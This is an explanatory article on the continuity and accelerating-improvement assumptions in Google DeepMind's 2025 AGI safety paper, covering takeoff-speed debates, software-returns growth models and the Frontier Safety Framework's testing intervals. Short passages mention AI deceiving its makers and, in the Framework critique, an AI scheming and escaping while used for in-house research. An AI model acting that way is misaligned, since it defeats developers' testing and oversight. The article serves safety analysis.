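# Google DeepMind's assumptions of continuous AI progress and accelerating AI research

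## The dispute over sudden and gradual AI progress before 2025

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published a safety plan that rests on two assumptions. The first, approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the inputs to AI development, which are computing power, data and research effort. The second, accelerating improvement, is that AI doing AI research could plausibly start a feedback loop in which progress keeps accelerating. Both can be true, because the first concerns progress per unit of input and the second concerns progress per year.

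### The April 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out both assumptions. Rohin Shah led its 30 authors, who included the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg. When Google (2025) announced the paper on 3 April, it described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper uses a higher standard, a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical work.

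"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" focuses on severe harm, meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks, Google DeepMind would let developers release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear, but it argues that they can't wait for the first case of severe harm. It compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to show by calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The paper concentrates on misuse, where a person sets out to do damage with an AI system, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It leaves honest mistakes by AI, and harms that arise from many parties interacting, to others.

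The plan has five assumptions under it:

1. **Current paradigm continuation:** developers will go on building the most advanced AI with today's broad methods for the foreseeable future.
2. **No human ceiling:** AI capabilities will not stop rising when they reach the level of the most capable people.
3. **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and before 2030 is plausible.
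4. **Potential for accelerating improvement:** automated research could feed on itself and speed up.
5. **Approximate continuity:** capabilities will scale fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort.

The third assumption explains why Google DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, one that a company could put in place quickly whenever it was needed. A safeguard that requires ten years of new theory is no use if the dangerous system arrives in four. Google DeepMind therefore favours measures that engineers can add to existing methods of training and running models. It acknowledges that this leaves out slower and more mathematical work, which it still thinks deserves funding.

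### Progress per unit of input and progress per year

In a hypothetical laboratory, models gain ten points on a broad test every time the laboratory doubles its inputs. Human researchers do nearly all the work at first, and the first doubling takes twelve months. Then the models begin to help, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Inputs, relative to the start | Points gained so far | Month |
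|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12 |
| 4× | 20 | 18 |
| 8× | 30 | 21 |
| 16× | 40 | 22.5 |

The results form a straight line when plotted against doublings of input, but a steepening curve when plotted against months: the first ten points took a year and the fourth ten took six weeks. The inputs in this example follow *x* = 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is in months, so they approach infinity at month 24. Growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last is called hyperbolic growth. A real laboratory would run out of some resource before month 24, and the formula would then stop applying.

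If the fourth doubling had added seventy points, by contrast, that would have been the kind of jump that Shah and colleagues assume will not happen. It would have looked abrupt on either axis, and nobody extrapolating from the first three doublings would have predicted it.

The choice of axis affects how much a laboratory's models can improve between tests. A laboratory that tests once a year finds ten new points in month 12 and could find any number in month 24. If it tests at each doubling of inputs instead, it never finds more than ten new points at a time, though it eventually has to test very often. This holds only if the inputs include the models' own research work as well as people's. Without the models' work, the same history looks like a sudden, unexplained jump in capability.

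### Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky

The idea of a runaway loop, in which machines design better machines, is almost as old as AI research. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, lectured at IBM in December 1958, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text is about artificial neurons, but near the end Good imagined a machine, perhaps costing $100 million, that could design a better machine. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

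Good made a separate claim that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near the critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore thought it was important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Shah and colleagues take the explosion seriously, but Good's claim that machines below the threshold would be of little use conflicts with approximate continuity. That claim now looks wrong, since people found many uses for AI systems long before any of them could design a successor unaided.

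In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. Readers know the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by Scott Alexander, recounts that Hanson expected gradual progress like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last.

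Yudkowsky offered five reasons to expect more abrupt progress. He began, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), with cascades, where one improvement opens the way to others of a different kind: farming led to trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. The second reason is cycles, in which a process's output becomes its input. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The neutrons from each fission caused an average of *k* further fissions. While *k* was below 1, the radiation rose each time the team pulled the control rod out a little, then levelled off. At *k* = 1.0006, it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. A change in *k* from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is therefore enough to turn a reaction that levels off into one that keeps growing. The third reason is insight, a piece of abstract knowledge that makes many problems easy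 to solve, as calculus did.

The next day, Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) added recursion, where a system improves the thing that does the improving. He showed that this can stop producing gains. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might let it find a few more savings, bringing the gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but the total never exceeds 25% because each gain is a fifth of the one before. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and also the rules by which it revised them. It became champion of a war game without having played a human before, but it still stopped improving. Yudkowsky called his fifth reason "magic", meaning whatever a cleverer mind finds that nobody can now imagine. Shah and colleagues list it as unknown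 unknowns.

These reasons challenge different assumptions. Fermi's *k* rose smoothly as the rod came out, but the reaction grew dramatically over the minutes that followed. Similarly, cycles and recursion can make progress arbitrarily fast in calendar time while it stays smooth relative to inputs. Insight is harder to reconcile with smooth progress relative to inputs, because a single idea might add far more capability than the effort of finding it would suggest. Shah and colleagues expect all five to play a significant part but still expect no large jumps relative to inputs, partly because such jumps have been rare in other technologies.

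In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the metaphor into a research question. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to produce more. He sketched three answers and assigned a value of *k* to each.

If *k* is below 1, the result is a fizzle. Suppose an effort *w* yields a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that return raises it to log(*w* + log(*w*)), which for a million units of effort differs from log(*w*) only in the fifth decimal place. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is what he called combustion, a steady rise in economic growth as AI takes over more of the world's thinking. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is far above 1, the result is an explosion. He argued for this case on the grounds that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection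 to produce each further gain in ability, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

Yudkowsky presented this as an open problem and asked for explicit return curves that historical evidence could prove wrong. The growth model that Shah and colleagues borrow from economics is roughly what he asked for.

### The case for gradual progress

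The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, in February 2018. Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the world. He also proposed a test, recorded by the research project AI Impacts, under which takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years would still require growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now.

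Yudkowsky rejected even this framing of the choices. In his late 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until the end, with no period of spectacular growth before it.

The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* places the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky in the period before AI matches people at everything. Both expect very fast progress after that. Progress could start suddenly only if there were a threshold below which AI adds almost nothing to AI research and above which it adds a great deal. Nuclear weapons had such a threshold, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not. Guns developed without one, starting out worse than crossbows and improving piece by piece over centuries. On this account, the old intelligence explosion argument gives a condition under which progress must be fast, but does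 not establish how the world reaches that condition.

The other gradualist Shah and colleagues cite is Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress, and measured its size in years of progress at the old rate. Computer chess, for example, had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts judged large discontinuities to be very rare across technologies and found no convincing argument that AI was an exception, though it considered the question open. It also noted that a self-improvement loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one from outside.

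Both of these measures are defined in years, so their conclusions may not apply directly to the 2025 paper. If automated research multiplied the inputs so quickly that world output doubled in one year, without first doubling over four years, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would not have happened, but approximate continuity could still hold. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it.

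The dispute matters to safety researchers because, if progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems to learn from. An AI that tries to deceive its makers and does it badly will come before one that can do it reliably, so researchers can catch it, study it and see which remedies work. They get more than one attempt. They may also be able to bootstrap, using aligned AI systems to align more capable successors. Someone who expects a true jump in capabilities has no reason to trust any of this, because tests on weak systems would reveal little about the strong one, no warning would come, and the first serious attempt would have to succeed.

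People on both sides tend to keep their view, since a clever person can usually fit a new result into either. Even continuous progress can come without warning if it was smooth in a quantity that nobody thought to plot until afterwards. Continuity also does not guarantee safety. Researchers could align each individual system quite well, and people could still end up with no power over a world they no longer understood.

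### The Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024

Google DeepMind was already using these ideas to schedule its tests a year before the paper. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 17 May 2024) announced a policy for testing the company's models for dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. The framework centred on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a capability could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

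The two capability levels for machine-learning research directly concern the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A model would reach the lower level if its wide use could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach the higher level if it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities".

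Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and at every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is computing power adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms, so a new training method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute on the same hardware. Google DeepMind also includes model size and dataset size in the figure, and estimated that a sixfold rise means a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the trigger as a sixfold rise in the computing power used for training. This is close, but a trigger based only on computing power would miss gains that came from better algorithms alone. Fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training run, can add abilities with little compute,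 so a second trigger makes sense.

One of these intervals is measured in inputs, and the other mostly in calendar time. In the hypothetical laboratory above, if inputs stand for effective compute, the first sixfold rise comes at month 20, the second three months and ten days later, and the third about seventeen days after that. The input-based intervals get shorter as progress speeds up. A three-month interval stays the same length, so by the end of the example everything of interest happens within one of them.

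The Framework also had a safety buffer. The company planned to make its early-warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them while it was still a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a threshold. The buffer works only if approximate continuity holds, because the tests would miss a model that went from failing them to crossing the threshold within one interval. If a model passed the tests before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add other protocols such as more precise tests.

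Critics noted that little of this was binding on the company. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing several AI companies' safety policies, responded within days in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*. He thought the testing plans were reasonable as far as they went, but pointed out that the company only aimed to test at the stated intervals and had not committed to doing so. He also complained that it had not tied particular safeguards to particular test results, had left out testing after a model's release, and had not made clear whether "deployment" included its own use of its models. This last omission is the most serious for accelerating AI progress, because a laboratory that automates AI research will do so in-house, perhaps well before any customer sees the model.

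A senior Google DeepMind staff member replied in the comments that the three-month interval was meant to cover models already in use and that the wording was poor. "Deployment" meant external deployment unless the text specified otherwise, though the machine-learning thresholds would require thought about internal use. The staff member added that because the science was so young, the company preferred to try out the Framework and fix its problems before making commitments, and that it was running dangerous-capability tests in the meantime. Stein-Perlman replied that he worried more about an AI scheming and escaping while the company used it for AI development. Staff conceded that the deployment safeguards dealt only with misuse. They had started there because they expected misuse to appear first, and they said misaligned AI would need further work.

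## April 2025: the case that AI could speed up its own development

Shah and colleagues claim only that a feedback loop in AI research and development (R&D) is plausible enough to plan for. They don't call it likely or give their own probability for it. Their case rests on a growth model from economics, estimates of the model's most important number, and the opinions of economists and AI researchers.

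Google DeepMind calls the two possible outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", using definitions from *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In both outcomes, AI systems do all the AI research and make their own software more efficient. Suppose efficiency rises by 10%. In a foom, their research output then rises by more than 10%, and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it rises by less than 10%, and progress slows down.

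### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only while the research effort keeps growing. Applied to software, it is

(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) = *θ* · *A*^(−*β*) · *I*^*λ*

where *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research input. The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, and the constant *θ* sets the overall pace.

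The exponent *λ* measures how much doing more research at once speeds up progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles progress. At *λ* = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the research input. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same research input produces half the growth rate it used to.

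The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research. If research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast, because at that rate the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is 2, each doubling of input eventually doubles efficiency twice.

While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Shah and colleagues then suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computing power *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this for *I* gives

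(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) = *θ* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate's path depends on the exponent *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the formula *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if *r* is exactly 1, it stays constant. The threshold works like the one for *k* in Fermi's reactor. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might affect growth, calls the hyperbolic case a software-only singularity because it needs no new chips.

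### Two worked cases

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long.

With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only about 15 times as long as the first, because 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15. With the values swapped, *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.6, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress never stops but keeps slowing.

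For a sense of scale, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the first automated doubling also took eight months, the two cases would go like this:

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second doubling | 7.5 months | 8.6 months |
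| First ten doublings | 5 years | 9.3 years |
| Next ten doublings | 2.5 years | 18.6 years |
| All later doublings | 2.5 years | no limit |

The cases barely differ at first, though the gap between them becomes enormous by the end. To tell early on which case was happening, researchers would have to distinguish a doubling that takes seven and a half months from one that takes eight and a half, in a quantity they can measure only roughly.

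*r* alone also doesn't determine how abrupt the acceleration would be, because that depends on the difference between *λ* and *β* as well as their ratio. With *λ* = 1.2 and *β* = 1, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take less than eight times as long as the first.

### Estimates from chess and other software

Good data on research at leading AI laboratories is scarce, so Shah and colleagues use evidence from other kinds of software. It comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the Epoch AI paper behind the article that defines foom and fizzle.

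The best data comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers keep unusually complete records. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time, and used the number of test runs per day as the research input. They found *β* = 0.476 and *λ* = 0.392, so *r* was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With those values, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, close to the second worked case. But *r* is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data does not rule out a foom.

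A quick way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which would make *r* 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. This method is reliable only when growth has become steady, and Stockfish's had not. In 2020, for example, its efficiency jumped when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

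For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for *r*, centred on 1, and updated it on that one data point.

| Field | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
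| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Shah and colleagues, like Epoch AI, report that the medians are above 1 but not to a statistically significant degree. That is true of three fields, but the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. The SAT solver result deserves the least trust, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from a remark in another paper that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

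Some of these figures also don't fit the model. The step *I* = *cA* depends on software that takes less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Either could improve without letting a laboratory run more copies. The chess figure does measure the compute needed to run a system, and Epoch AI gives it more weight than the others because the chess data is better.

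Still, software looks much more promising for a feedback loop than most research. Erdil and colleagues put *r* at about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and others had earlier estimated it at 0.32.

### Experiments and new chips

Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the model, which bias its results in opposite directions. One makes the model too optimistic about growth, because it assumes that AI software improves through thought alone. Researchers also have to run experiments, many of them on large numbers of chips, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

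The other simplification is that the stock of chips stays fixed, when it will almost certainly grow. This makes the model much too pessimistic. In the second worked case, the growth rate is proportional to *c*^0.5 · *A*^(−0.1), so one doubling of computing power offsets the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find over five doublings of software efficiency. If chips doubled more often than that, progress would accelerate even with *r* at 0.83. A value below 1 therefore implies a fizzle only if the stock of chips barely grows.

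Epoch AI made a similar distinction. It judged accelerating growth likely if AI automates R&D while the computing power available to run it grows. It did not find strong evidence for a singularity from software alone, partly because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that new algorithms depend on new hardware. Shah and colleagues cite the same estimates to show that such a singularity is plausible. The two conclusions are compatible because a safety plan has to cover outcomes even when the evidence for them is weak.

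### Economists and AI researchers

Economists disagree widely about explosive growth, which usually means growth roughly ten times as fast as today's. Shah and colleagues cite several who doubt it. William Nordhaus argued in 2021 that it depends mainly on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. He looked for signs of this substitution in economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to American GDP over ten years. In a 2018 survey of expert economists, the median forecast was that the world economy would grow about 2% a year through to 2100.

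On the other side, Davidson's 2023 model gives a median of three years between AI that could do 20% of human cognitive work and AI that could do nearly all of it, with effective compute growing ten-thousandfold in that time. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the chess estimate, reviewed twelve arguments for and against explosive growth and gave it even odds of happening by the end of the century. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation with Erdil as first author, can produce world economic growth above 30% a year by 2045. By default, it assumes returns to software research of 1.25, a value taken from the 2024 estimates across several fields, although the chess figure was lower.

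Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will be able to replace workers in general. If it can, a broad range of models predict explosive growth, because a company can add AI workers far faster than a country can add people. Those who expect modest growth mostly doubt that AI will be able to replace workers in this way soon.

However, none of these forecasts bears very directly on the feedback loop inside an AI laboratory. Acemoglu's ten-year GDP forecast could be right even if AI research accelerated sharply, provided the new systems spread slowly through the economy. Rapid economic growth without a sharp acceleration in AI research is also possible. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu expected the economy to double every year or two eventually, but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Shah and colleagues rely on both men's work in arguing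 for acceleration, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect it to come from the whole economy, not from AI systems rewriting their own software.

The survey evidence is about high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In surveys since 2016, most AI researchers who answered have given at least an "about even chance" that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. The median probability given for explosive growth within two years was 20%. That is high enough to matter to a safety planner, though it comes from experts in building AI, not in economic growth. The estimates also apply only after machines have overtaken people at everything, whereas AI could begin speeding up its own development once it was good at AI research alone.

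### Estimates since April 2025

Later estimates have not settled whether *r* is above or below 1. They have mostly shown how much the answer depends on factors the simple model leaves out.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, simulates the same loop with computing power held fixed. Forethought considers *r* above 1 possible but the evidence mixed. Its model adds the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes the moment AI takes over the research.

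A fizzle can be very fast at first. In the second worked case, if automation raises research input tenfold overnight and *λ* = 0.5, the growth rate roughly triples, and the first doubling takes about two and a half months instead of eight. Progress then slows, but it does not fall back to its old pace until software is 100,000 times as efficient. Getting there takes between six and seven years, compared with eleven at the old pace. For people trying to keep AI safe, the first year or two of this fizzle would be harder to handle than the same period of a foom with no initial speed-up.

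Ho and Whitfill (2025) revisited the estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using the number of published papers as the research input, they again got central values of *r* above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and a higher one for language models, with a 90% interval wholly above 1. They then based the research input on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers after the release of ChatGPT. These inputs together grew about 3.2-fold a year while the efficiency of language-model training grew about threefold, which puts *r* at roughly 0.96.

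That figure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. But Ho and Whitfill found that accounting for the computing power experiments need lowers *r* by much more. They assumed that computing power accounts for two-thirds of effective research input and thought for one-third. If the number of chips is fixed, eight times as many AI researchers then do only twice as much useful research, since the cube root of eight is two. This cuts each of their estimates of *r* by two-thirds, to below 1. In the first worked case, it lowers *λ* from 0.6 to 0.2, and each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last.

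The one-third rule is an assumption about how far extra thought can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps through cleverer or smaller experiments. Economists describe this with a number *ρ*, which is zero under the rule that Ho and Whitfill used and becomes more negative as thought and chips get harder to substitute for each other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows how much the result depends on *ρ*. With *ρ* at −0.5, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only four times as fast. The limit is 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. Sceptics have taken their values of *ρ* from studies of the broader economy, and it is far from obvious that AI research resembles a typical industry in this respect.

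Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate directly how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, it could do so well enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development, but in a version built around experiments at the frontier, it could not. Which result holds depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to the largest models.

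The time that experiments take is another limit. In the simple model, progress can become almost instantaneous with enough researchers, but some experiments have to finish before others can begin. An Epoch AI report of July 2026, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that this could delay a singularity even after AI has automated R&D.

In the newest calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the return to research, *r*, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments had each been growing about threefold a year. The same shortcut overstated *r* for chess, and it depends on accurate growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training the largest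 models to tenfold for the whole process. With inputs still growing threefold, those would make *r* about 0.83 and 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues also asked how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. In the fully automated model, research input rises in step with software efficiency. In a real laboratory, better algorithms first have to make models more capable, and more capable models then have to make research more productive. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength needed for that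 acceleration. They call this a rough calculation, and they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

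## April 2025: the case that capabilities will not jump

If AI research accelerates, Google DeepMind can keep testing its models only if each is a modest step up from the last. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that general capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data. The assumption concerns general capabilities, so one surprising score on a single test does not violate it. A burst of progress from automated research does not violate it either, because that research counts as an input. But if capabilities began to rise drastically faster for each unit of input, that would count as a jump, even without a visible break in the curve.

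The plan can absorb some surprises. A sudden gain is tolerable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Not too large:** a model does not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The harms that the plan covers mostly require complex plans, and an unreliable model will probably fail somewhere along the way.
2. **Not too frequent:** surprises are rare enough that the company can afford an emergency effort for each one.
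3. **Not too general:** the gain stays within a narrow ability. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at planning to carry out an attack.

Less predictable capability gains require a wider safety margin. If gains were completely unpredictable, no company could feasibly protect against everything its next model might do.

### Jumps in other technologies

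The first argument for continuity applies to any field in which thousands of people spend billions of dollars trying to improve one thing. They split the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the gains add up instead, one breakthrough has little effect on the total. With a hundred equally important lines of work, a tenfold gain in one raises the total by only 9%. Researchers also go after the easy gains first, so a single insight that causes a large jump becomes harder to find.

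As historical evidence, Shah and colleagues cite a search that Katja Grace's group at AI Impacts published in 2021, which looked for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. The group found several jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because finding them took an extensive search, Grace concluded that the base rate was low. That is reasonable, but a low base rate is not very reassuring for a plan to prevent severe harm if a single jump of that size in general capability would defeat it.

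The argument also has a gap, which Google DeepMind acknowledges. A new training method could start out well ahead of the one it replaces, because it may follow its own scaling law, as transformers (the design behind today's language models) did when they replaced an older kind of network. Google DeepMind considers such a jump unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Average scores and single tasks

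Some of the evidence from AI itself comes from tests that cover many skills. In 2024, David Owen extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute used to train the model. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted well for the scores of many model families on eight standard benchmarks. The most important factor, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly with compute over a 100,000-fold range.

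Owen's margin is wide. If the forecast is 50%, the real score could be 30% or 70%. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at sixfold intervals, which are not much shorter than Owen's tenfold interval.

Gadre's forecasts are much tighter, but they are for an average across tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 individual tasks that Gadre's team had tested and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve that researchers could extend from small models to large ones. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply. The results also depended on details of the set-up. On a commonsense quiz, scores fluctuated in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's.

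Average performance across tasks can be predictable even when performance on individual tasks is not, because the irregularities partly cancel out. Only one of the irregular patterns, a flat stretch followed by a sudden improvement, is a jump that would surprise a safety team. So the finding does not refute the claim about general capabilities. It is more of a problem for the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds concern particular abilities such as cyberattack.

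*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, reports that many researchers now use pretraining loss as a better predictor of abilities than compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they learned from the same data. A laboratory that changes its data between models can't rely on this relationship.

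### Sudden gains on one task

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend. Shah and colleagues accept that this happens, but report that the jumps were no more than 50 percentage points on most of the tasks in question. They found only a few jumps from chance to above 90% in the literature, including GPT-3's on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise when its outcome suggests the opposite. In both cases, compute had risen about tenfold or more since the previous model, a bigger increase than developers usually make. Ruan's team also found that they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities once they had more models to plot.

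Some jumps may come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most apparent cases on BIG-Bench involved multiple-choice questions or exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a perfect answer. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, a token being a word or part of one, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
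|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as a model improves, but the number of perfect answers barely rises until the model gets about 80% of tokens right, and then it climbs steeply.

Shah and colleagues doubt that this rescues their assumption, because the right-hand column is often the one that matters. The same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack that needs ten steps in a row to work. Hindsight is also a danger, since researchers may think of the smooth measure only after the other one has jumped. Some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass its tests, have no obvious smooth measure.

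Newer work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation for sudden jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks, the results fell into two groups, successes and failures. The chance of success rose continuously with size, but a series of ever larger models could show either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on their starting points. Switching to a continuous measure did not remove the effect.

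*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to a single training run. Its experiments used ten random starts at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task.

Those models are tiny by current standards. If frontier models behave the same way, though, the best possible forecast for a particular ability is a probability. Suppose a third of training runs at the next size would produce a model that can do some dangerous task. The laboratory will do only one such run, and the resulting model will have either most of the ability or almost none. Approximate continuity can still hold as long as different abilities arrive at different times.

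### Thresholds in reasoning

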